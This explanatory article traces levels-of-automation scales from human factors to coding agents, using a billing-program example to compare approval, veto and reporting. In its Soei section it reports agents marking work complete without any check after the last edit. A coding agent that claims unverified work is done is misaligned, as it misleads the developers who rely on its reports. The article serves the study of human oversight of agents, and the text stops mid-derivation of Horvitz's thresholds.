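# Levels of automation for software agents: when they act, propose or ask

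## Graded scales of automation and what a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language-model system that edits files, runs commands and uses tools over many steps to complete a software task. Whoever deploys one must decide how much it does before a person reviews its work. The agent can act (carry out a step by itself), propose (prepare a step that takes effect only after someone approves it) or ask (request information before choosing a step).

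Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, faced this question in cockpits, power plants and undersea vehicles long before language models existed. From the 1970s onward, they built graded scales of possible answers. Each position on such a scale, called a level of automation, specifies whether the person or the machine decides, and which of them acts. Autonomy means how much an agent does without a person's prior approval. It is a design choice, distinct from the agent's capability, so a team can require even a very capable agent to get approval for each command.

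Graded scales treat automation as a matter of degree, but not every definition allows this. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) gives a definition it describes as widely accepted, which covers only a process that controls a task "without human intervention". The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which a device partially or fully takes over a function that a person performed or could have performed. Most work with coding agents is partial automation under this second definition.

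### One run, from request to pull request

Suppose a developer tells an agent that the billing program rejects invoices dated 29 February, and wants the fault fixed.

The agent starts by reading the repository, the folder that holds the program's code and its history. It lists the files, searches for the date check and opens the file that contains it. The language model only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, and passes each result back to the model, which then produces the next call. A run repeats this loop, often for a long time.

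After finding the check, the agent makes a plan, which might be to correct the leap-year rule, add a test for it, and repair the customer records that the old rule wrongly marked invalid. It then edits the files and runs commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. The commands install a missing library, build the program, and start a migration, a script that rewrites stored data. The agent runs the tests, reads the failures, and edits again until the tests pass. Finally, it opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others review before anyone merges it into the shared code.

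A person can take part at nearly every point in this sequence. Before the run, the developer words the task and sets what the agent may touch. After the reading, the agent can ask a question, such as whether to repair the invalid records or delete them. It can present the plan and wait. It can ask for approval of every edit, or only of commands. A request to permit one specific action, such as the migration, is an approval prompt. The developer can also interrupt during the run by stopping it or typing a correction. A reviewer then sees the finished change in the pull request. A check-in is any moment when the agent pauses for a person, whatever its form.

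The entry points differ in what a reviewer can still prevent. Rejecting the pull request keeps the edits out of the shared code. But if the migration has already run against the live database, it has rewritten the customer records, and rejecting the pull request does not restore them.

### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

Most later work starts from a scale developed for undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles from a distance, in particular their mechanical arms and sensors, and how that control changes with the degree of automation. They constructed ten levels from five verbs. As Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Sheridan and Verplank assigned each verb to either the person or the computer: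 "gets" (the options), "selects" (one of them), "starts", "approves" and "tells" (the other what happened).

The original table ran to three pages. Later authors mostly print a condensed form, with slightly different wording in each. The version below follows Gawron's, with the person's part stated explicitly.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Makes every decision and takes every action |
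| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Follows it or not, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then carries out the action | Vetoes, or lets the time run out |
| 7 | Carries out the action, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
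| 8 | Carries out the action, and informs the person only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Carries out the action, and informs the person only if it decides to | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The levels that matter most for coding agents are 5, 6 and 7, and the migration shows how they differ. At level 5 the agent proposes the command and waits for approval. At level 6 it displays the same command with a countdown of, say, one minute, then runs it unless the developer objects. If the developer is at lunch and doesn't respond, the customer records change at level 6 but not at level 5. At level 7 the agent runs the migration at once and reports that it has done so.

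The step from level 4 to level 5 is easier to miss because the computer suggests a single course of action at both. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar, 2018), which applies the ten levels to software, gives a wording that separates the two. At level 4 the person still makes and implements the final decision, while at level 5 the computer implements it once the person agrees. A developer who reads a suggested fix and types it in is at level 4. One who clicks a button to have the agent apply the fix, perhaps after reading less of it, is at level 5.

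The scale has no level for asking. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers the person options, and from level 7 up the levels differ only in what it reports. No level describes a computer that stops to ask the person for information it lacks. A question with a list of possible answers somewhat resembles level 2 or 3, but the agent that asks whether to repair or delete the records doesn't know what the developer intends, and that could happen at any level. The scale therefore covers acting and proposing, and a designer has to decide separately when the agent should ask.

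A run doesn't have a single level either. The same agent may edit files in its own working copy at level 7, seek approval for the migration at level 5, and submit a pull request, which is also level 5 for the shared code. Calling the agent "a level 7 system" hides these differences, which a designer needs to see.

### A separate level for each stage

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens kept the ten levels of automation, lightly reworded, but let each of four kinds of function have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. These correspond to four stages in a simple model of how a person handles a task, which Hornbæk and colleagues call sensory processing, perception and working memory, decision-making, and response selection.

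Each stage has its own range of automation, from low to high. For acquisition, the textbook's low example is a system that mechanically moves a radar sensor to lock on to a target, and its moderate example is one that sorts incoming information by priority. Analysis ranges from extending a trend line to summarising data to suit the context. Examples for action include a photocopier that sorts, collates and staples and, at the high end, a system that lands an aircraft automatically. The ten numbered levels strictly describe only the third stage, the choice; for the other stages, "high" and "low" are looser terms.

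The billing run is easier to describe with four settings than with one. Reading the repository is acquisition, and few developers would want to approve each file the agent opens. Tracing the rejected invoices to the leap-year rule is analysis. Whether to patch the rule or replace the whole date library is a choice, and running the migration is an action. A designer could set a high level of automation for the first two and a low level for the last two, a combination that a single number could not represent.

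The line between analysis and choice is the hardest to draw in practice. Hornbæk and colleagues treat analysis as inference, whereas a decision carries assumptions, stated or not, about how harmful or valuable the possible outcomes are. An agent that reports "the rule rejects 29 February" has made an inference. If it goes on to repair the records, it has also judged that wrong repairs would do less harm than leaving customers with invalid invoices, and nobody may have told it so.

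In aviation, systems that guard against the same danger can leave the pilot different amounts of choice. A system that warns a pilot of the ground ahead and recommends a manoeuvre is at level 4, because the pilot can ignore it. According to the textbook, one that takes over when the pilot fails to act is somewhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how much time it gives the pilot and what it reports. The level can also change during use, which is called adaptive automation. For example, a system might take over more when a lot of information arrives at once and hand control back afterwards.

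Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also gave designers a procedure with a distinctive order. The designer first identifies which of the four stages to automate and picks candidate levels for each. The designer then assesses how those levels would affect the people involved, using four criteria: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in), complacency and loss of skill. If the levels do badly, the designer changes them. Only levels that pass are assessed against the second set of criteria, which includes the automation's reliability and the consequences of its wrong decisions and actions. The designer may then have to change the levels again before they are final.

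Hornbæk and colleagues describe a popular strategy that reverses this order by automating every task a machine can do, for efficiency or to save money. The person is left with whatever the designers found too hard or too expensive to automate, so nobody has designed that person's job. The equivalent for coding agents would be to raise the level of automation as the agent's code passes its tests more often. Test results measure reliability, but not whether the developer still understands the program, which comes first in the 2000 model.

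Reliability takes more than one number to describe. A spell checker can miss misspelled words, and it can flag correct ones. Too many false alarms tire people and make them distrust it. Hornbæk and colleagues add that a less reliable system may be acceptable if users can get the raw data in a form they can digest, or if they know where the automation tends to fail. A developer who can read the changed lines and the test output has the raw data in that form, provided there aren't too many lines to review.

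For high-risk decisions, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advise keeping automation of the choice itself low or moderate. The computer may gather and analyse information and suggest actions, but a person should stay involved in the decision. They accept a high level where mistakes do little harm, or where events move too fast for a person to respond, as with the aircraft about to hit the ground. Software work is seldom that urgent. A migration against the live database of customer records can nearly always wait until the developer is available, so on this advice it would belong at level 5 or below.

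### Out of the loop

The effect on people comes before reliability because someone has to take over when automation fails. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes people slow or unable to take over. Kaber and Endsley trace it to removing the operator from direct, real-time control. They list several effects: people overlook changes they should act on, trust the computer too much, lose track of the state of the system, and forget how to do the work by hand. These effects show in normal operation, but more so when something breaks.

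Two of their cases come from aviation. One engine of a Boeing 747 gradually lost power over the Pacific, but the pilot didn't notice because the autopilot was compensating. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In the other case, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew had relied on an automatic warning system instead of checking the settings themselves, and the system failed. The aircraft crashed, killing all but one of the people on board.

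The Detroit accident is also an instance of automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less carefully than its error rate warrants. By this definition, a person who never checks a pocket calculator is not complacent, because it almost never errs. According to Kaber and Endsley, complacency usually arises with highly reliable automation, which people easily come to trust, and it leads them to control the process less accurately or detect failures late. It also occurs outside cockpits. Hornbæk and colleagues note that when automatic cues guide users' attention, users neglect the areas without cues, and that spell checking has a similar effect.

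Endsley describes an "automation conundrum", in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take control when they must. If that is right, better coding agents will not by themselves make supervision safer, because they will fail less often but leave developers less ready for the failures that remain. Keeping everything manual would not solve the problem either. Gawron cites Earl Wiener's 1987 observation that the manual end of the range brings heavy workload and fatigue, while the automatic end brings boredom, complacency and declining competence.

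So researchers looked to the middle. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed a shorter scale in 1995, in a paper on the out-of-the-loop problem itself. Gawron gives its five levels:

- **None.** The person decides and acts, and the system does nothing.
- **Decision support.** The system suggests, and the person still decides and acts.
- **Consensual AI.** The system decides and acts, with the person's agreement.
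- **Monitored AI.** The system decides and acts, and the person can only veto.
- **Full automation.** The system decides and acts, and the person does nothing.

The use of "AI" in these names long predates language models. Decision support covers levels 2 to 4 of the older scale, consensual AI matches level 5, monitored AI matches level 6, and full automation covers level 7 and up. The five levels therefore do not distinguish an agent that reports each command from one that reports none. That simplification is reasonable for studying whether a person can take over, but the older scale is better for choosing how a coding agent should report its work.

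Coding agents most often offer the two middle positions, approval and veto, but these may not keep the developer in the loop. Kaber and Endsley count a person who accepts or rejects a computer's actions as already out of the loop, a "passive information processor" who has to understand choices they did not make.

They wanted an intermediate level to give the person a share in the work. Their own taxonomy, also of ten levels, assigns four functions (monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one, implementing it) to the person, the computer or both together. At the "batch processing" level, the person generates the options and selects one, and the computer only implements it. At the "supervisory control" level, the computer does all three and the person shares in the monitoring. The term "decision support" differs in meaning between scales, since the computer implements the choice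 in this taxonomy, whereas the person does so in the 1995 scale.

By this account, a developer who works out the leap-year fix and has the agent type it is in a different position from one who reads and approves the agent's fix. Both have authorised the change, but only the first has had to work out what was wrong with the date check. Experiments are needed to show how much that helps when something later breaks.

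## How the scales were adapted to software work

Since 2018, researchers and programmers have adapted the graded scales to software at least ten times. Most of these adaptations have five or six numbered levels, from no automation to full automation, but the levels measure different things. Some measure who makes a decision, as the older scales do. Others measure how large a goal the developer hands over, what work the developer still does, or how much evidence supports the agent's claims. The same behavior can therefore put an agent at level 3 on one scale and level 5 on another.

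### One library upgrade, four levels

Suppose the billing program handles dates with an old version of an outside library, and the library's maintainers no longer fix security faults in that version. A developer tells a coding agent to move the program to the current version. The agent installs the new version, then edits forty files because several functions have new names. It runs the tests until they pass. The new version also stores times with a time zone, so the agent changes the database schema, the definition of the tables and columns that hold the program's data. Finally, it deploys the program by installing it on the servers that customers use.

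The developer has set different rules for different steps:

- The agent upgrades the library and edits the files by itself, then reports what it changed.
- It runs the tests whenever it likes and leaves the output in a log.
- It needs approval for the schema change.
- Before deploying, it waits ten minutes in case the developer wants to stop it.

The developer reads the summary of the test results but not the edited files.

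The session spans four of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. The upgrade and the edits are at level 7, because the agent acts and then informs the developer. The test runs are at level 8, because the developer has to go and look. The schema change is at level 5, which requires approval, and the deployment is at level 6, which allows a limited time for a veto.

### Who decides, and where the work takes effect

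Feldt and colleagues built a taxonomy, AI-SEAL (AI in Software Engineering Application Levels), to help companies judge the risk of using AI. It keeps the ten levels of automation and also classifies AI by type and by one of three points of application. "Process" covers AI that helps with development without directly altering the code, such as a tool that analyses test results. "Product" covers AI that changes the source code, and "runtime" covers AI that affects the program while it is running. Risk rises from process to runtime because mistakes are harder to reverse near or after deployment. It also rises with the level of automation, because people have less time to reverse a decision.

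In the example, running the tests is process work at level 8, and the upgrade and edits are product work at level 7. The schema change is harder to classify, because the agent alters a live database but isn't part of the running program. In borderline cases Feldt and colleagues advise choosing the higher point of application, where people have less time to intervene. The schema change (level 5) and the deployment (level 6) therefore both count as runtime work. The second dimension explains the developer's rules, which give the agent more freedom where its mistakes stay in a working copy than where they reach customers.

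Feldt and colleagues tried the taxonomy on 15 workshop papers, twelve of which described process work. Of the 15, eleven were at level 4 or below and four were at level 7 or 9. None was at level 5 or 6, so the sample had no examples of the approvals and vetoes that coding agents now commonly offer. Feldt and colleagues also qualified their rule about risk, accepting that for some tasks an AI's decision might be less risky than a person's, and that a high level of automation may do little harm if the surrounding system limits its effects. Running tests in a disposable copy of the program is one way to limit them.

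*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) starts from Endsley and Kiris's five levels to grade how much autonomy developers are willing to accept for a task, rather than what a tool can do.

| Level | The developer | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| L1, none | Decides and acts | Has no role |
| L2, decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests |
| L3, consensual | Decides, and must sign off before the result takes effect | Acts |
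| L4, monitored | Can veto | Decides and acts |
| L5, full automation | Has minimal involvement | Decides and acts |

They marked two boundaries in this table. The action boundary lies between L2, where the AI only advises, and L3, where it starts producing the work. An agent that only tells the developer which files need editing is below this boundary. The decision-making boundary lies between L3, where the developer must give approval, and L4, where the developer can veto but doesn't have to approve.

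At the consensual level of the 1995 scale, the system decides with the person's agreement. Choudhuri and colleagues changed this level (L3) so that the developer decides, which assumes that approving an action amounts to deciding on it. By Kaber and Endsley's account, it does not always. A developer who approves a schema change without examining it is at L3, and so is one who first works out how the change affects old invoices.

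On this scale, the deployment, the upgrade and the edits are all at L4. The upgrade and the edits are included because Choudhuri and colleagues count the power to override an action afterwards as a veto. But the ten-level scale separates a veto beforehand (level 6) from a report afterwards (level 7). The test runs, which nobody oversees, are at L5. Only the schema change is below the decision-making boundary.

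### Ladders modelled on self-driving cars

The best-known automation levels outside research are those for cars. In the version from the engineering society SAE, a level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3 the driver must be ready to intervene, at level 4 the car drives itself within a limited area or in certain conditions, and at level 5 it can drive itself anywhere. Several authors have borrowed this sequence for software, but they disagree about what corresponds to driving.

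Schieferdecker, in *Augmenting software engineering with AI*, stayed closest to the question of who chooses. Her taxonomy, ai4se, sorts research papers by the purpose of the AI, the software activity it serves, the type of AI and its level:

- **L0:** no AI-assisted automation.
- **L1:** the AI recommends options, and the developer chooses and adapts them.
- **L2:** the AI selects among predefined options.
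- **L3:** the AI selects by itself in simple, standard cases.
- **L4:** the AI works without the developer.

An approach that spans several levels gets the highest one. The whole library upgrade would therefore count as L3 because the agent makes the routine choices itself, and the grade would not show that the developer has to approve the schema change. That omission may not matter in a survey of research, but a team setting permissions needs to know about the approval.

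Other authors graded the size of the job. Melegati and Guerra (2023) proposed six levels for software tools, with names ranging from "informer" and "suggester" through "local generator" and "global generator" to "full generator". In *Agentic Software Engineering*, Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) graded how broad an instruction a machine can carry out. At level 1, a tool predicts the next few characters. At level 2, it turns a description of a planned change into a block of code. At level 3, it turns a technical goal, such as adding a caching layer, into a detailed plan of changes. A level 4 agent receives a mandate for one domain, such as keeping the payment service reliable, and sets the technical goals itself. A level 5 agent could do the same in unfamiliar domains.

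"Move the billing program to the current version of the library" is a technical goal, so the whole session is at level 3, whether the developer approves every command or none. If the developer had instead told the agent to keep the billing program secure, and the agent had found the outdated library itself, the session would look more like level 4. Hassan and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to formulate goals, and agency as the capacity to carry out plans towards a given goal. By those definitions, the developer's approval rules don't affect the agent's autonomy.

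The comparison with cars is weakest when a single number has to describe both how much the system does and how closely a person must watch it. One number can do this for a car because a car has one task. In software, a developer can hand over a broad goal and check every step, or hand over a narrow goal and never look at the result.

Dan Shapiro's ladder, published in January 2026, grades the developer's job instead. In *The Five Levels*, Shapiro says he has seen dozens of companies move through the same tiers, which reminded him of the levels the US road-safety agency published for cars in 2013. Willison (2026) lists the tiers from zero in a commentary also called *The Five Levels*. Level 0 is "spicy autocomplete", level 1 is a "coding intern" that writes unimportant snippets, and level 2 is a "junior developer" whose every line the person still reviews. At level 3 the AI writes most of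 the code and the person becomes a full-time reviewer. At level 4 the person works on specifications and plans, like the manager of an engineering team. Level 5 is the "dark factory", which turns specifications into software without people.

The library upgrade is at level 4 on this ladder because the developer relies on the test summary. If the developer read all forty edited files, the same agent with the same permissions would be at level 3.

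Schieferdecker called full automation "rather unrealistic" for complex industrial software, but Willison describes a small team at StrongDM that already works much as level 5 requires. Nobody on the team reviews the code, and much of the agents' work goes into testing, tools, demonstrations and simulations of related systems. The team made its methods public in February 2026. Willison found what it had built in a few months very convincing, though this is one observer's impression of a single team.

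In *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, Phoenix argues that a level on Shapiro's ladder is a property of the repository, not of the developer or the model. He reports working at level 4 on his own code, where strict type checks and automatic behavioural tests show the agent when it is wrong. On a client's old code, which has no types and unreliable tests, he says he drops back to level 2 with the same model. This is one programmer's experience, but it shows that the ladder leaves out whether the tests can catch the agent's mistakes. The developer of the billing program, for example, can rely on the test summary only if the tests would catch a wrong date.

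Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)*, grade a tool's configuration together with the task and the conditions in which it works, so a product has no level by itself. One of their main criteria is fallback responsibility, which in driving means who takes over when the automation cannot continue. They rated 30 configurations of current tools and put six at L1, nine at L2 and fifteen at L3. None reached L4 or L5, because none met the fallback criterion for those levels. Three independent raters using the same manual agreed exactly on 28 of the 30. The raters used public documentation, so their agreement shows that people can apply the scale consistently, but it does not show how the tools behave.

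Under the fallback criterion, the level of the library upgrade depends on what happens if the schema change stops halfway. If the developer has to repair the database, the session is presumably L3 at most, even though the deployment can go ahead while the developer is away.

### Levels named after the person's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after what is left for the user:

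- **L1, operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- **L2, collaborator:** both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent plans and acts, but asks the user for preferences and guidance.
- **L4, approver:** the agent involves the user only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password or approval for a consequential action.
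- **L5, observer:** the user can read a log and press an emergency switch that stops everything.

The upgrade is at L4 because the agent makes its own plan and stops only for the schema change. The ten-minute countdown doesn't clearly fit any level, because an approver has to agree before a consequential action goes ahead, and an observer's switch would stop the whole agent rather than one deployment.

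This scale includes asking, which has no level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Suppose the old invoices record a time but no time zone. An L3 agent would ask the developer what matters in choosing one. An L4 agent would pick the company's own time zone and seek confirmation, offering alternatives only if the developer refused. Both agents stop for a person, but the L3 agent stops before it has formed a proposal. If the developer knows that half the customers are abroad, they are more likely to mention it in response to the L3 agent's open question.

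Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in "autonomy certificates". An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Changing the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent certified only for editing code would need a new certificate if it were given a tool for changing databases.

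To measure the level, they suggest running the agent on test tasks with no help at first, then adding more user involvement in each round until it reaches a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone is at L5, and one that succeeds once a user can approve or reject its actions is at L4. Because this procedure measures how much help an agent needs, it fits poorly with their main argument that designers choose autonomy separately from capability. A very capable agent would pass the first round and count as L5, even if its designers had built it to stop for approval before every schema change. The procedure also doesn't test whether the agent reliably stops when it should, which a certificate has to show.

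They also point out that agents one level apart may pose similar risks. An L5 agent that completes a dangerous task alone is about as risky as an L4 agent that completes it after one easy approval, so the protection L4 gives depends on how carefully the approver reads the request.

### Levels that an agent has to earn

None of these scales requires an agent to prove anything before a team raises the agent's level. Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, propose such a requirement in *Soei* (2026), which attaches a condition to each level. Their system, also called Soei, records what coding agents do and treats "done" as a claim that needs independent evidence.

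| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| L0, suggest | Propose code that a person applies | None |
| L1, assisted edit | Edit files in a workspace | Records that separate successful edits from attempted ones, and a report of how often work comes back unverified |
| L2, verified edit | Hand back edits without approval for each step | Every claim verified or flagged, few unverified hand-backs, no leaked credentials |
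| L3, multi-agent autonomy | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | A record of the exact file versions passed between them, and a target share of verified claims |
| L4, unattended delivery | Merge and deploy within a policy | Signed records of where each product came from, success confirmed by independent tests, and a log that auditors can replay |

An agent would earn its level separately for each class of task and could lose it, for example if a new version of the model left more work unverified. In the library upgrade, editing without step-by-step approval requires the evidence for L2, and deploying requires the evidence for L4, with or without the countdown. The table doesn't cover schema changes.

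Khan and Kumar K S analysed 45 working sessions from April to October 2026 to see how agents perform by this standard. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 136 (42.2%) had a check between the edit and being marked complete. This is far below the proposed L3 target of 95%, which the agent would therefore have missed.

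All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. The prototype also records that a check ran but not whether it passed, and according to the paper, the gates from L2 upwards need that information. Even a passed check would not prove the code correct. Still, the kind of failure the paper counted would be easy to miss in the library upgrade. If the agent edits one more file after its last test run, the developer sees a summary of passing tests that ran on an earlier version of the code.

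### Where the scales disagree

The table below gives the level of each step. Where a scale grades the whole session, the same level appears under every step.

| Scale | What it grades | Upgrade and edits | Tests | Schema change | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides and acts | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Feldt and colleagues | The same, and where the work takes effect | Product, 7 | Process, 8 | Runtime, 5 | Runtime, 6 |
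| Choudhuri and colleagues | Who decides and acts | L4 | L5 | L3 | L4 |
| Schieferdecker | Who selects among options | L3 | L3 | L3 | L3 |
| Hassan and colleagues | How broad a goal the developer sets | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapiro | What the developer still does | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4 | L4 | L4 | L4 |
| Khan and Kumar K S | What the agent may do on given evidence | L2 | L2 | Not covered | L4 |

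The rows differ even on which step is the most automated. The ten-level scale ranks the test runs highest because nobody watches them, while Soei's gates rank the deployment highest because it requires the most evidence. The same session is also "level 3" or "level 4" on several of the scales for unrelated reasons. When a vendor advertises a level 4 coding agent, a buyer can't tell whether it stops for approval (Feng and colleagues), runs overnight from a specification (Shapiro) or looks after a whole domain (Hassan and colleagues).

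### The case against levels

The objection to such scales predates coding agents. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. A single level for a whole system doesn't show which cognitive functions belong to the person and which to the computer, or how that division changes between phases of a mission. The board wanted designers to state the division and allow it to vary by phase.

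Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods went further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They listed as myths the beliefs that levels of autonomy are scientifically useful and that autonomy has only one dimension. They distinguished self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. An agent that could complete the schema change alone, but whose developer forbids it to, is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness. Any numbered scale can encourage another of their myths, that full autonomy is always desirable.

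Some of the software scales imply that higher levels are better. Hassan and colleagues label their levels SE 1.0 to SE 5.0, like versions of a program, and describe a path towards "Autonomous SE". Phoenix writes about climbing the levels. Feng and colleagues disagree, arguing that greater autonomy does not simply make a better agent and that greater capability is useful at every level. They recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work, where a wrong action has serious consequences and someone must be accountable.

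Endsley replied to the critics in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). She argued that designers still have to decide how to divide the work, that levels describe the available options, and that decades of experiments had found that the level affects performance, workload and situation awareness. *From Here to Autonomy*, her 2017 review, treats the level as one of several design choices, along with others such as when control passes between person and machine and how much detail a person's instructions must contain.

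Her reply is persuasive for a level attached to a particular function, which an experimenter can vary while holding the rest constant. It is less persuasive for a level attached to a whole product. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already partly addressed the objection in their 2000 model, which lets each stage of a task have its own level. Choudhuri and colleagues considered that model but chose a single scale because one level per task let them compare tasks such as coding and mentoring. That is a good reason in a survey, but a developer writing permissions for one agent does not need that comparison.

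Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, come closest to answering the objection for software. (They are not the same group as Hassan and colleagues.) They divide an agent's authority into four parts: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller tasks, starting new tasks, and changing how the people and agents work together. The level then depends on the situation:

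AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

Here the context includes factors such as regulation and the phase of development, and the collaboration pattern includes who has to approve what. The same agent could therefore deploy a prototype on its own but need approval to deploy a billing program.

The scale separates four kinds of authority but then combines them into five levels, AL0 to AL4. An agent has none of these authorities at AL0 or AL1, though at AL1 it may make suggestions. It gains execution at AL2, decomposition and initiation at AL3, and the power to reorganise the collaboration at AL4. Four authorities allow 16 combinations, but the levels cover only four. For example, no level fits an agent that monitors libraries for security faults and opens a task for each one but may not fix anything, because it can initiate tasks but not execute them.

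The library upgrade shows a similar problem. The agent divided the work into steps, started a schema change that nobody had mentioned, and needed approval for it, which matches AL3. Hasan and colleagues estimate that AL3 systems usually fall at levels 6 to 7 of the ten-level scale, but the schema change was at 5 and the test runs were at 8. The developer's original list of rules preserves these differences because it has a separate rule for each kind of step. However, someone has to write a rule for every kind of action the agent might take, including those nobody has thought of yet.

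## A decision rule for acting, proposing or asking

In the 1990s, researchers building software assistants for email and calendars developed a general method that can cover actions nobody thought of when writing permission rules. The assistant estimates how likely it is that the user wants its next action. If the estimate is above a threshold, the assistant acts. Otherwise, the user decides. It is hard to choose the threshold and to know how far to trust the estimate.

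### Two thresholds, set by the user

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab described such assistants in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, Maes wanted to solve the problems of competence (how an agent acquires the knowledge it needs to help) and trust (how users can feel comfortable delegating to it).

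*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an agent that watches a user handle email and stores each situation with the action the user took. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the most similar stored situations (five, say), uses the actions stored with them to predict what the user will do, and computes its confidence in the prediction. If the confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. If it is also above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent carries out the action without asking and adds it to a report that the user can open at any time. Acting this way is level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, because the user has to open the report to see what the agent did.

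The user sets both thresholds separately for each type of action. An agent might need a confidence of 0.7 to file a message and 0.95 to delete one. Maes and Kozierok suggest higher do-it thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse. In 1995 remarks archived by Elon University, Maes explained that users should know "the cost of a mistake for a particular task" and adjust the agent's autonomy to it. A news agent that picks a dull article, for example, does little harm.

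The agent computes its confidence as follows:

confidence = (1 − (d_predicted / n_predicted) / (d_other / n_other)) × (n_total / N)

Here N is the number of past situations the agent considers. d_predicted is the distance from the new message to the nearest past one where the user took the predicted action, and d_other is the distance to the nearest one where the user did something else. n_predicted and n_other count the situations of each kind that are similar enough to matter, and n_total is their sum. Suppose the agent considers five past messages, all similar to the new one. Four went to the predicted folder, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and the fifth went elsewhere, at a distance of 0.5. The confidence is (1 − 0.05/0.5) × 5/5, or 0.9.

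That 0.9 means that the past cases are similar and mostly agree, not that the agent has a 90% chance of being right. Its actual accuracy may be higher or lower. Maes and Kozierok's remedy was to show users a graph of past predictions, right and wrong, at their confidence levels, so that users could set the do-it threshold above most of the wrong ones. When they tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems, the agents' predictions came to be mostly correct, and almost all the wrong ones had low confidence scores. The users were simulated, however, and Maes and Kozierok expected agents to learn more slowly from inconsistent real people.

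Below the tell-me threshold, these agents could consult other users' agents but could not ask their own user a question. *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998) shows why that matters. A user files everything from David Fleming under "David" and everything with the subject "Hockey pool" under "Hockey". Then David Fleming sends a message about the hockey pool. The two folders score 2.272 and 2.201, almost a tie, so the confidence formula gives about 0.04 at most and the agent does nothing. But it has already narrowed the choice to two folders, and the user could choose between them with one click.

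Fleming and Cohen added a third setting, the "bother threshold". Their agent computes a "clarification factor" from how close the scores are, how important the candidate actions are and how often it has recently interrupted the user. If the factor exceeds the threshold, the agent asks the user. Otherwise it saves the question in a box on the screen for the user to open later. After the user answers, the agent proposes a rule for similar messages.

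Low confidence can therefore have two causes, which call for different responses. An agent may have seen nothing like the present case, or it may see two plausible readings of what the user wants. Asking the user is most useful in the second situation. The coding agent that has found invoices wrongly marked invalid, and doesn't know whether to repair or delete them, is in that situation, as is the mail agent with its two folders.

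### Thresholds from costs and benefits

A user who sets the probability threshold for acting at 0.9 by feel can't easily tell whether 0.8 would be better. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives the threshold from the value of each outcome. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant that reads the email a user has just opened and estimates the probability, p, that the user wants to schedule something. Horvitz trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on p, LookOut does nothing, asks whether the user wants an appointment, or opens the calendar and fills one in.

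For the choice between acting and waiting, there are four outcomes, since the user either wants the service or doesn't, and LookOut either acts or waits. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, u, between 0 and 1. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

waiting: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

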